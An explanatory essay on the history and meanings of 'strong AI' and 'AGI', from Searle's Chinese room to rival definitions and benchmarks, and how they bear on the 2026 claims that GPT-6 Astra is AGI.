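# "Strong AI" and "artificial general intelligence": what the terms mean, how useful they are, and how researchers and the public hear them

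## Where "strong AI" and "AGI" come from and what they mean

"Strong AI" has two established meanings. In philosophy, it is the claim that a computer running the right program literally has a mind and understands things. The American philosopher John Searle named this claim in 1980. Elsewhere, it means a machine with broad ability, at human level or above, whether or not it has a mind. People who work on such machines now mostly call them artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term for which researchers have proposed many rival definitions. AGI is usually contrasted with narrow AI, a system for one task or a limited set of tasks, such as playing chess or routing telephone calls.

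Neither meaning implies the other. A machine could do every job that people do without understanding anything, and an artificial mind could be not very intelligent. People use "strong AI" for both meanings. Promoters of "AGI" preferred that term partly because it avoided this confusion, but it has since become ambiguous in a different way.

### Searle's claim about minds

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, asked what philosophical weight to give computer simulations of human thinking, and distinguished two views. Weak (or "cautious") AI is the view that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind because it lets psychologists state their hypotheses more precisely and test them more rigorously. Strong AI is the view that a computer with the right program really is a mind, that it understands and has other cognitive states, and that its program therefore explains how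 people think. Searle had no objection to the weak view. The strong view is best called the strong AI hypothesis, because "strong AI" later came to refer to machines.

Searle's example was the work of Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale, who had written a program that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, human readers answer no, although the story doesn't include that detail. Schank's program could do the same because it held a representation of what people generally know about restaurants. According to Searle, partisans of strong AI claimed that the program literally understood the story and that it explained how people understand it.

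Searle argued against this with a thought experiment now known as the Chinese room. He knows no Chinese, and he imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him how to match symbols by shape alone and which ones to hand back. The people outside call the batches a script, a story and some questions; they call the rules a program and the symbols he returns answers. He becomes so good at this that nobody reading the answers could tell them from a native speaker's. He still understands no Chinese. Yet he has everything a computer has when it runs the program, so running the program cannot by itself be enough for understanding.

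The best-known objection is that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese, even though the man does not. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The man would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. This reply probably does not settle the matter, because a defender can say that the memorised program forms a second system inside the man, which does understand Chinese. When Searle answers that this second system only knows which symbol follows which, he comes close to assuming what he wants to prove, which is also his complaint about his opponents. Others proposed putting the computer in a robot with a camera and arms. Searle answered that the man in the room could receive the camera's output as more Chinese symbols without knowing that they came from a camera.

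Two of Searle's concessions matter more for the later history of the term than the argument itself. First, he put no limit on what a machine can do. His argument assumes that the room's answers are flawless, so a machine that outperformed every living person at every task would not contradict him. Second, he accepted that machines can think. He wrote that people are machines that think, and that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours would presumably think too. But he denied that anything could think solely because it runs the right program.

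### How "strong" came to describe a machine

Searle used "strong" to describe a claim, one that asserts more than the weak version. Within 25 years, the word had come to describe the power of the machine. Tyler, in *Against Strong AI*, a short talk arguing that people should drop the term, attributes the change to a misunderstanding. Listeners overheard experts arguing about the strong AI hypothesis and could not see what the argument was about, because they thought that a machine that behaves in every way as if it thinks does think. They noticed that supporters of machine intelligence were on the side of "strong" and sceptics on the side of "weak", so they took the words to describe capability. Tyler remarks that "strong" is an odd word for a clever machine, but close enough to "powerful" for the misreading to spread and eventually displace the original meaning.

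This is plausible, but it is a reconstruction, since Tyler gives no dated examples of anyone making the mistake. His summary of Searle is also slightly inaccurate. He describes the weak hypothesis as the claim that machines merely act as though they think, whereas Searle's weak AI is about the usefulness of computers to psychologists. Searle's own wording probably contributed to the change. His abstract applies the label "strong AI" to any attempt literally to create intentionality artificially (intentionality is the philosopher's word for the way thoughts are about things). Used this way, the label already names a project, and it is a short step to applying it to the machine the project is meant to produce.

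Searle also anticipated one version of the redefinition. Some critics told him that engineers would one day build devices with whatever causal powers a mind needs, and that those devices would count as artificial intelligence. His only objection was that this trivialised strong AI by redefining it as whatever artificially produces cognition, which left no precise thesis to test. Later users of the term went further and dropped the question of cognition in his sense altogether.

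The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the capability sense of "strong AI" clearer by contrasting it with "narrow" AI instead of "weak" AI. "Strong" could still describe a bold claim when its opposite was "weak", but as the opposite of "narrow" it has to mean something like "broad". TechRadar's *Ray Kurzweil’s 1991 AI predictions feel strikingly familiar today* revisits an early interview in which he spoke of systems that emulate human intelligence "within a narrow domain". By 2005 he was using both terms. In a passage that Treder quotes, he described narrow AI as machine intelligence that equals or exceeds human intelligence for specific tasks, and pointed out how much of it was already in use, routing e-mail, diagnosing heart disease, landing aircraft and investing money. Strong AI, in his usage, is machine intelligence with the full range of human intelligence.

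The new meaning let people ask when strong AI would be built. The Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005) reproduces Kurzweil's estimate, from Forbes, that a functional equivalent of the whole brain needs about 10 quadrillion calculations a second. IBM's Blue Gene/L computer could then do 100 trillion, a hundredth of that, and Kurzweil expected the full amount to cost $1,000 by around 2020. The remaining problem, as he saw it, was finding the algorithms, which he hoped to get by reverse-engineering the brain. The figures are open to dispute, but a forecast like this makes sense only if "strong AI" means a machine. Faster hardware has no bearing on Searle's hypothesis, because he objected that running a program on any equipment is not enough to produce a mind.

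### The coining of "AGI"

The earliest reported use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in a paper about war, *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Gubrud, at the University of Maryland, wrote it for a conference on molecular nanotechnology, the hoped-for manufacture of goods atom by atom. The paper sets three conditions for advanced artificial general intelligence. The system must be about as complex and as fast as a human brain, or more so. It must be able to learn things of a general kind and draw conclusions from them. And it must be able to replace a human mind at practically every stage of industrial or military work that now requires one.

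The last condition is the most important to Gubrud's argument. He wanted to know when a machine could replace a human brain in running a mine, analysing intelligence data or planning a battle. He said explicitly that such a machine need not be "conscious" or have any other competence that its work does not require, which left Searle's question out. He cared about replacement for military reasons. He argued that people set the pace of weapons production, and that they get tired, make mistakes, go home to rest, and sometimes refuse to take part in senseless wars. Once machines replaced them, a state would have a war machine that it could order into action without delay or resistance. He thought the technology might come within the first few decades of the 21st century.

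Few people in AI seem to have noticed Gubrud's paper, and the phrase came into the field separately. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were putting together a book about ways to build powerful AI, with abilities as broad as a person's and at least as good. Their provisional title was "Real AI", which Goertzel knew was too controversial because it implied that other people's AI was not real. He e-mailed friends for something better, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but liked the alternatives less. Someone pointed him to Gubrud's paper only some years later.

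Goertzel misremembers the book as having appeared in 2005. Springer published the hardcover on 30 November 2006 with a copyright date of 2007, so others are correct to cite it as 2007.

Goertzel knew that Kurzweil already used "strong AI" for roughly the same thing, but he had two objections to the term. First, its natural opposite is "weak AI", and he thought it needlessly insulting to the people who made existing systems to call those systems weak, when IBM's Deep Blue, for example, played chess very strongly. Kurzweil avoided this by using "narrow" instead of "weak", but Goertzel and Pennachin found "strong" and "narrow" an awkward pair. Second, philosophers were already using "strong AI" for Searle's hypothesis. Although Goertzel was trying to avoid confusion, his own summary blurs the original meaning by describing the hypothesis as the idea that if a system behaves as if it has a mind,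 we should assume that it has one. Searle was attacking a claim about programs, and he agreed that we would credit a robot with a mind if it behaved enough like us, so long as we knew nothing about how it worked.

Goertzel defends the term "AGI" by citing its link to the familiar word "AI" and to the "g factor", the general intelligence that IQ tests are supposed to measure. He concedes that nobody has an entirely clear idea of what intelligence is, and that no real system will ever be completely general, since each will be better at some problems than at others. Systems can still be more or less general, and he treats how general a system is as separate from how intelligent it is.

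In early usage, "AGI" referred to a near-term goal, which is easy to miss now. The book's editors distinguished AGI work from ordinary AI research by its aim of engineering general intelligence in the short term.

### Breadth, level and mind

Goertzel's distinction between generality and degree of ability helps keep the terms clear. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a *Scientific American* article of September 2026, Musser gives the examples of a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, which were barely articulate but general. None of the capability terms specifies whether a system has a mind.

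| Term | Breadth | Level of ability | Does it imply a mind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI | One task or a limited set | Anything, including far above human | No |
| Human-level AI | The range of things people do with their minds | About that of a person | No |
| AGI, or strong AI in the capability sense | Most cognitive tasks | Matches or exceeds people; the exact threshold is in dispute | No |
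| Superintelligence | Virtually every field | Far better than the best people | No |
| Strong AI hypothesis | Makes no claim | Makes no claim | Yes, that is the whole claim |

People don't always keep the meanings in the table separate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence, or else are asking whether the machine is conscious or has a soul. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the US Marine Corps University website, treats superintelligence, AGI and strong AI as the same thing: an intellect that greatly exceeds human abilities in every useful domain.

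Some of this merging has an argument behind it. Gubrud reasoned that reproducing human intelligence in a computer would probably mean surpassing it. The machine would not tire or lose concentration, it would have direct access to fast processors and databases, and its owners could copy it without educating each copy for twenty years. The mathematician I. J. Good went further in a 1964 paper, quoted and discussed in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (jefftk, 2026). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, which could design better ones again. If Gubrud and Good are right, human-level AI may be a very short stage on the way to superintelligence. But that is a forecast, and building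 it into the definition makes the opposite view impossible to state.

### Three ways to read "strong AI is impossible"

If the claim "strong AI is impossible" is about consciousness or understanding, no performance could refute it, because the Chinese room already performs perfectly. Refuting it would take a well-supported theory of what makes a brain state a state of understanding, and that theory would have to imply that running the right program is enough. The evidence needed also depends on how much the speaker is ruling out. Searle held only that a program alone cannot produce understanding. Someone who says that no artificial thing could have a mind is making a much stronger claim, which a working artificial nervous system might refute, provided people agreed that it had a mind.

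If the sentence is a claim about breadth, a single working machine could refute it. Gubrud's third condition suggests the test, which is whether the machine can do essentially all the jobs in industry and the military that now need a human intelligence. The human brain is a physical object with this breadth, so anyone who says "impossible" and means more than "a long way off" also needs to explain why no other physical object could have it. Agüera y Arcas thinks the claim is already refuted. In his view, AGI arrived with machines that had language, because there is no fixed limit to what people can ask of them. Goertzel disagrees and thinks current systems still lack a creative spark.

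The third reading is about superiority, so only a machine well beyond the best people in virtually every field would refute the claim. A machine that did the work of a competent professional in every occupation would refute the claim about breadth but not this one. A calculator doesn't refute it either, because it is far better than people at only a narrow range of tasks. Anyone defending the claim that such a machine is impossible would have to argue that intelligence has a ceiling near the human level. Goertzel's remark to Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point" is an argument against such a ceiling.

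The three readings are easy to confuse. Suppose a philosopher who accepts Searle's argument tells a legislative hearing that strong AI is impossible. A legislator who knows the term from Kurzweil will take this to mean that no machine will replace the workforce. The philosopher did not claim that, and may well think that machines will do all of that work without understanding any of it.

Claims of success have the same problem. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, and Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, said he personally thought so too. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither man gave a definition or a test.

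### A hypothesis about reassurance and worry

How people understand these terms depends partly on whether they work on AI. Insiders are people who research or build AI systems, including academics and the staff of frontier laboratories (the companies that train the most capable models). These two groups need separate treatment wherever their work or incentives differ. Outsiders are people who do not work on AI, such as the general public, journalists, officials and legislators. Searle was an outsider by this definition, and so, it seems, was Gubrud, whose subject was arms and nanotechnology. Insiders adopted Searle's term, "strong AI", and reinvented Gubrud's, "artificial general intelligence".

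The hypothesis is that words like "strong AI", "AGI" and "superintelligence" reassure insiders, because they put danger in a category that is separate from everyday research and a long way off. The second part of the hypothesis is that the same words worry outsiders more than a plain description of the technology would.

Both halves are claims about what words cause. A poll showing that the public fears AI more than researchers do would support neither, because the two groups differ in what they know, what they earn from the technology and much else. A proper test keeps the technology the same and changes only the name.

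For insiders, the first half predicts that a researcher may dread AGI and yet be untroubled by the model she is training. It would gain some support if researchers answered questions about the risks of their own work by saying that such risks belong to AGI. An experiment could provide stronger support. Some researchers would read about dangers from "AGI", while others would read about the same dangers from later versions of the systems they work on now, and the first group should feel less responsible for them. It would count against the prediction if the two groups answered alike, or if the researchers who use the term most also expected AGI soonest and worried most about present systems. The editors who introduced the term meant to build AGI in the short term, so they at least were not using it to keep the subject at a distance. A harder problem is that some researchers may have concluded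 on technical grounds that human-level machines are far away, in which case their calm comes from that conclusion and not from the term.

If people are reassured because AGI seems far off, the effect should also weaken as AGI seems closer, and it should be weakest among the staff of laboratories whose executives say that AGI is here.

The corresponding experiment for outsiders would give two random groups the same description of what a system can do, call the system "AGI" or "superintelligence" for one group and "AI" for the other, and compare how worried they are. More worry in the first group would support the second half. Equal worry would count against it, and so would a finding that most people don't react to "AGI" because the term means little to them. Without the shared description, the result would be hard to interpret, because superintelligence is by definition more powerful than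 most AI and people who fear it more may be responding sensibly to that power rather than to the name.

Until somebody runs such tests, there are only impressions, and they are mixed. Musser writes that the term AGI has "fanned fears" of human displacement or worse, but this is a journalist's judgement, unsupported by measurement. In the same sentence he credits the term with steering trillions of dollars of investment, and many investors are outsiders too. Kurzweil presented it as good news when he told Forbes readers in 2005 that the hardware for strong AI was on its way.

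## How definitions of AGI become tests, and why they disagree

Checking the September 2026 claims that AGI had arrived requires deciding what to measure and how much of it is enough. Researchers have chosen at least five measures: the reward a system could collect across every possible environment, the share of paid work it can do, its rank among skilled adults, its profile on tests of mental ability, and how efficiently it learns something new. These are different quantities, not rival estimates of the same one, as Aguilera Briones (2026) points out about three of them in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*. Two people can therefore agree about everything a system does and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

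Even an agreed definition can lead to a bad test. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's nonverbal cues. Test takers can also look unintelligent only because they don't know the procedure. Alan Turing's imitation game, which a machine passes if judges can't tell its typed conversation from a person's, has both overrated and underrated its test takers. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) reports that judges have mistaken clearly unintelligent programs for people, and at least one person for a machine. A judge explained that no human being would know that much about Shakespeare.

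### Legg and Hutter's formula

Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "AGI" to Goertzel, and Marcus Hutter surveyed some 70 informal definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one: an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned this into mathematics. An agent is anything that chooses actions, whether a program or a person pressing buttons. An environment is anything that answers those actions with an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins if it is right. Almost any game, puzzle or exam fits this pattern, and the goal is always to collect as much reward as possible. The agent's universal intelligence is

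Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

where:

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action in light of everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is one environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward. The sum Σ runs over every environment that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ.
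- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference machine (an idealised general-purpose computer). A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop will print it. A long irregular string has high complexity.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Every extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the score.

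Environments need weights because there are infinitely many of them, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter favoured the simple ones, following Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is the best. IQ tests rely on the same principle. The expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits those four numbers equally well and gives 58.

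If there were only three environments, A, B and C, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits, the formula would give them weights of 0.25, 0.125 and about 0.031. A specialist that earns the full reward of 1 in A and nothing elsewhere would score 0.25. A generalist that earns 0.6 in all three would score 0.6 × (0.25 + 0.125 + 0.031), or 0.244. The specialist narrowly wins, which is awkward for a measure of breadth. On another reference machine, the description of A might take 3 bits and that of B might take 2. The specialist's score would then fall to 0.125 while the generalist's stayed at 0.244, so the generalist would rank higher even though neither agent had changed.

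Legg and Hutter acknowledge this problem. Switching machines can change an environment's complexity by at most the length, in bits, of the program that one machine needs to imitate the other. They regard this limit as good protection and expect the choice between simple reference machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents. But the change in the toy case was only one bit. *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025) cites a more damaging result, that a suitable choice of reference machine can make any software agent optimal.

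The formula has no threshold for AGI. The highest score goes to AIXI, a theoretical agent that always chooses the action with the highest expected reward and that no computer could run. An agent that acts at random scores near the bottom. Nobody knows where people would score. Legg and Hutter suggest that people might not do especially well compared with some learning algorithms, because so much of the brain is specialised for human senses. In theory, Deep Blue scores below a crude program that only keeps statistics on which actions have led to rewards, because that program can pick up simple patterns in many environments while Deep Blue can only play chess.

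However, nobody can calculate a real system's score, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter call their formula a definition, not a practical test. They argue by analogy that if mathematicians defined randomness as passing a particular set of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. They think it is better to define the concept cleanly and accept that every test of it is imperfect. An approximate test could average an agent's results over randomly generated environments, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) proposes a workable approximation. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) points out that the formula can also be used with a smaller set of environments. That makes measurement easier, but someone then has to choose the set, which the formula was supposed to make unnecessary.

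### Economic definitions

In 2005 the American AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test", which AI programs would pass by being able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. Progress is gradual, measured as the share of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. OpenAI's 2018 Charter, its statement of principles, instead sets a threshold, defining AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". High-level machine intelligence, the term used in surveys of researchers, is stricter than either because it covers every task and adds a condition about cost.

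These definitions are attractive because they are hard to meet by training a system to pass an exam. For example, an employer who pays for a finished set of accounts finds out whether they are right.

"Most economically valuable work" has no fixed meaning until someone says whether to count occupations, hours or wages. A system that did everything highly paid office staff do might cover a large share of wages but a much smaller share of hours. Employment figures also depend on more than ability. A hospital may keep a doctor in a job that a machine could do because the law requires a human signature or because patients prefer a human, and a company may replace staff with a machine that does the work worse but costs less. What counts as economically valuable can also change. If machines make a kind of work very cheap, it shrinks as a share of what people pay for, and the work machines still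 can't do becomes a larger share. A system could therefore improve every year without getting closer to meeting the definition.

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) raise the more basic objection that such definitions reduce complicated social, scientific and engineering questions to economic measures. Raising one's own child, for example, is demanding work, but the Charter's definition leaves it out because nobody pays for it.

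### Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, replaces the single threshold with a series of levels. A system at the "Emerging" level equals or slightly exceeds an unskilled person. "Competent" means at least as good as the median skilled adult, "Expert" means the 90th percentile, "Virtuoso" the 99th, and "Superhuman" better than everyone. Each level has a narrow and a general version, so a chess program can be superhuman and narrow while a chatbot is emerging and general. Aguilera Briones reports that the paper rated frontier language models as Emerging AGI, and that Competent AGI, which no public system had then reached, is closest to what most people had meant by AGI.

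Dividing AGI into levels settles some disputes that are only about the word. People who disagree about whether AGI arrived with the first chatbots or is still to come may be talking about different levels.

Morris and colleagues wanted a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, but did not supply a finished list. This is the weak point of their proposal, because two teams with different lists could put the same system on different levels. Placing a system at a percentile also requires results from a large sample of skilled people on the same tasks, which most AI benchmarks don't have. A model's score of 70% on a set of problems does not by itself show whether the median professional would score 50% or 95%.

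### The ability profile

*A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in October 2025, defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They chose which abilities to test using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying how people's results on different mental tests correlate. From it they took ten broad domains, including reasoning, memory and perception, and they adapted human tests to measure AI systems in each. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. These totals don't show how "jagged" both models' profiles were, with strong results on tests that depend on knowledge and very weak ones in some basic abilities, especially storing long-term memories.

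Each domain is worth a tenth of the total. A system with perfect marks in nine domains and zero for long-term memory storage would score 90%, which sounds close to AGI, but as an employee it would have to relearn its job every day. The total is useful for following progress, but an employer could probably learn more from the lowest scores about what the system can be trusted to do.

Tests designed for people may not measure a machine's general ability. A short vocabulary test can indicate a person's general ability because people's abilities tend to rise and fall together. A machine's abilities may not, and the jagged profile is evidence that they don't. A good result on some reasoning problems may therefore be a poor guide to how a machine will do on other kinds. The choice of abilities to test also depends on the period. Anna Ivanova, a psychologist at Georgia Tech, told IEEE Spectrum that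 before encyclopedias and the internet, people saw knowing many facts as a mark of intelligence, and that they now increasingly value the ability to reason about new problems.

### Skill acquisition and the ARC-AGI tests

The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much practice it had. He rejects skill itself as a measure because a developer can give a system almost any skill by supplying enough training data or programming the answers by hand, so high performance may reflect the developer's effort more than the system's intelligence. Bennett notes that Chollet's mathematics resembles Legg and Hutter's and also uses Kolmogorov complexity.

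Chollet's ARC-AGI tests are meant to measure this with puzzles that need almost no prior knowledge. ARC Prize, which runs them, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a person can, as efficiently as a person. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the third version of the test, launched in 2026. The AI system being tested plays unfamiliar games on a grid without instructions. It has to explore, work out the rules, guess what counts as winning and plan its moves. ARC Prize also gave the games to about 500 members of the public, who between them solved every game. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. This leaves out everyone who gave up, so the baseline is somewhat higher than the typical player's standard.

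Scores on the test rose very quickly. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

The main weakness is the word "efficiently", because a learner can use many kinds of resources. ARC-AGI-3 counts actions within a game, but not the training text, electricity or money a model uses. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to consume the whole internet, or use vast computing power for the simplest query. By his standard, a model could match people on ARC-AGI-3 and still be a very inefficient learner. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suspect that even a well-designed benchmark like ARC encourages researchers to chase high scores, and that media attention makes this worse.

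### The claims of September 2026

Greg Brockman's claim was more tentative than the headlines. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement of GPT-6 Astra, he said that "we're into the AGI era now". But he did not commit to a particular model. He said it might be the previous one, Astra or the next, and that "somewhere in there" OpenAI would cross most people's threshold. He called AGI a "blurry thing" and recalled that OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise. The AGI Society also quotes him as saying that for him personally "we're there", citing this interview. The published transcript does not contain those words, so they may come from another occasion.

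Jensen Huang was less cautious. He replied to the launch on X that AGI had arrived. The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI* reproduces the post, the rest of which was about the processors his company sells. OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of them, he wrote, and another 400,000 would soon come online. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes that this was his second such declaration of the year. The first cited the popularity of AI agents, which is not a criterion in any of the five families of definition. Huang could still be right, but his commercial interest is a reason to look for evidence from somebody else.

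### GPT-6 Astra under the five definitions

| Definition | Most relevant evidence about Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter's formula | None; nobody can compute the score | None, and the formula has no threshold |
| Economic definitions | Tests of computer and office tasks | None, for lack of a measure of the share of work it can do |
| Levels of AGI | Many separate benchmark scores, few comparisons with skilled adults | Emerging at least; Competent not established |
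| *A Definition of AGI* | Published scores stop at GPT-5 | None, for lack of a measurement |
| Efficiency of skill acquisition | 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 | Not AGI on present evidence, according to ARC Prize |

Only the last of these definitions has a direct measurement, and it produced two very different numbers. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software around a model that controls which tools it can use and what it remembers between requests, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes. With the Provider Adapter, OpenAI's software also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that they still fit.

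This memory had a larger effect than letting the model think for longer. With reasoning switched off, Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, far above its best result in the Standard harness. OpenAI had already found something similar with its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its low scores on the test puzzled the company because it had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how keeping the reasoning and condensing the conversation raised the scores.

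The fair comparison between Astra and Sol uses the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, a very large improvement in a single generation. Many news reports, including TNW's by its own admission, instead compared Sol's 7.8% with the 99.9% Astra scored on a different harness. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness built by Nvidia, so near-perfect play on ARC-AGI-3 seems to be within reach of several strong models when the software around them is good enough.

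It isn't obvious which score to use when judging whether Astra is AGI. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the test under the Standard conditions, and Astra does not meet that requirement. The argument for the Provider Adapter is that human players can also remember what they were thinking a minute ago, without being penalized. The adapter also uses documented features that any developer can switch on, so OpenAI did not build it to beat this one test. Astra's reliance on the adapter is therefore a fairly weak reason to deny that it is AGI, but a good reason not to compare the two scores as if they came from the same test.

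ARC Prize's other, stronger reason is that the games are small, their rules never change at random, and each has a definite goal, while much of what people learn has none of these features. The organisation therefore said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It has kept to that position, so it cannot fairly be accused, as sceptics often are, of inventing a new requirement each time a machine meets the old one. It says that Astra represents meaningful progress, but that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

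OpenAI's launch post nevertheless quotes Greg Kamradt, a colleague of Knoop's, as saying that Astra had effectively reached human parity "on the benchmark", a qualification that headlines could easily drop. The results support this limited claim well. At its highest reasoning setting in the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize acknowledges that it had expected people to keep their lead on this measure even after machines could finish the games.

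People are still far ahead if efficiency is measured by energy. ARC Prize estimates that the electricity equivalent of a participant's brain activity cost about 0.6 cents for a 90-minute session of roughly nine games. The 99.9% run cost $18,817. That price for computing covers much more than energy, but the gap is too large for the other expenses to explain. Astra therefore plays these games as efficiently as a person when efficiency is measured in actions, but probably not when it is measured in energy.

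### Four definitions without a direct measurement

The evidence on whether Astra meets the economic definitions is indirect and mixed. The AGI Society lists OpenAI's figures of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and 41.4% on a benchmark of automation tasks. TNW reports that in the testing firm Artificial Analysis's own evaluation, Astra improved on long knowledge-work projects but declined by a similar amount on a set of tasks weighted by economic importance, and also did worse than before on banking support. None of these results shows what share of the world's work Astra could do. Much paid work is physical, and a model that runs only on computers would need a body to do it. Astra is therefore unlikely to meet the Charter's definition yet, if the definition is read literally, but this is an inference and not a measurement.

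Some of OpenAI's own numbers also changed after publication. TNW reports that Fortune compared saved copies of the launch post and found changes to five figures. Astra's rate of false statements went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, use the term "benchmaxxing" for rerunning evaluations under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI gave a more innocent explanation, saying that scores routinely move in the last hours before a launch because the configuration and grading are still changing. Either explanation is a reason to give more weight to tests run by outsiders.

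On DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* ladder, Astra must be at least Emerging if its weaker predecessors were. It is unclear whether Astra is Competent, because that level depends on rank among skilled adults, and the results published at launch are mostly percentages of problems solved. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* says that Astra qualifies as Competent, but by a definition Forrester had published 13 months earlier. "Competent AGI" is the lowest of four stages in Forrester's scheme but comes above Emerging AGI in DeepMind's, so the two uses of the term are not equivalent.

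Nobody can guess Astra's score on the ability profile from GPT-5's, because it depends heavily on long-term memory. In its Standard ARC-AGI-3 runs, Astra kept notes in its own shorthand, recording where objects were and which moves should come next. Brockman told Stratechery that he considers it a detail whether a system's memory is in the network or in a scratchpad, so long as the system can learn and adapt. But someone who applied a human memory test strictly might say that a person who can remember only by reading a notebook has a serious memory disorder. Until the testers decide whether such notes count as memory, Astra's score could vary by as much as ten points on this question alone.

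The AGI Society's comparison, dated 10 September 2026, covers many more tests than these five. It includes the imitation game and the "coffee test", often attributed to Steve Wozniak, in which a machine must make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. It also includes a list of ten difficult and very different tasks from Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would count success at eight of them as strong evidence of generality. For some older tests, the Society could cite only results from earlier GPT models. It found no generally accepted empirical test of AGI, and noted that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on several of the proposed dimensions.

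It also draws attention to the less obvious mistake of combining different systems' achievements when judging whether a company has built AGI. Around the same time, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. But a more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had only helped to formalise and check it. A company's achievements add up to AGI only if one system is responsible for them, because the term was meant to exclude a collection of specialists, each excellent at one thing.

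Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, told the Australian Computer Society that ARC-AGI-3 measures a very specific part of AGI. He said the word "general" probably means there will never be a single test for AGI.

### Is AGI an essentially contested concept?

In the 1950s the British philosopher W. B. Gallie coined the term "essentially contested concepts" for concepts whose proper use people dispute endlessly, even though nobody in the dispute is confused. "Art" and "democracy" are standard examples. Calling something a democracy both describes and praises it, and people who value different things about democracy will apply the word differently no matter how much they learn about a country's constitution.

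Aguilera Briones argues that AGI has several of the features on Gallie's list. "Intelligence" is a term of praise, it has many parts that people can rank differently, its meaning shifts as new cases appear, and the rival parties know that they disagree. He does not claim that AGI meets all of Gallie's conditions. He predicts that more evidence about capabilities will not by itself end the dispute, because the definitions differ on what counts as the achievement. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reach a similar view by comparing AGI with privacy. They cite an argument that disagreement over what privacy means is useful because it lets the concept adapt to new technology, and they recommend treating disputes over AGI as signs of conflicting values.

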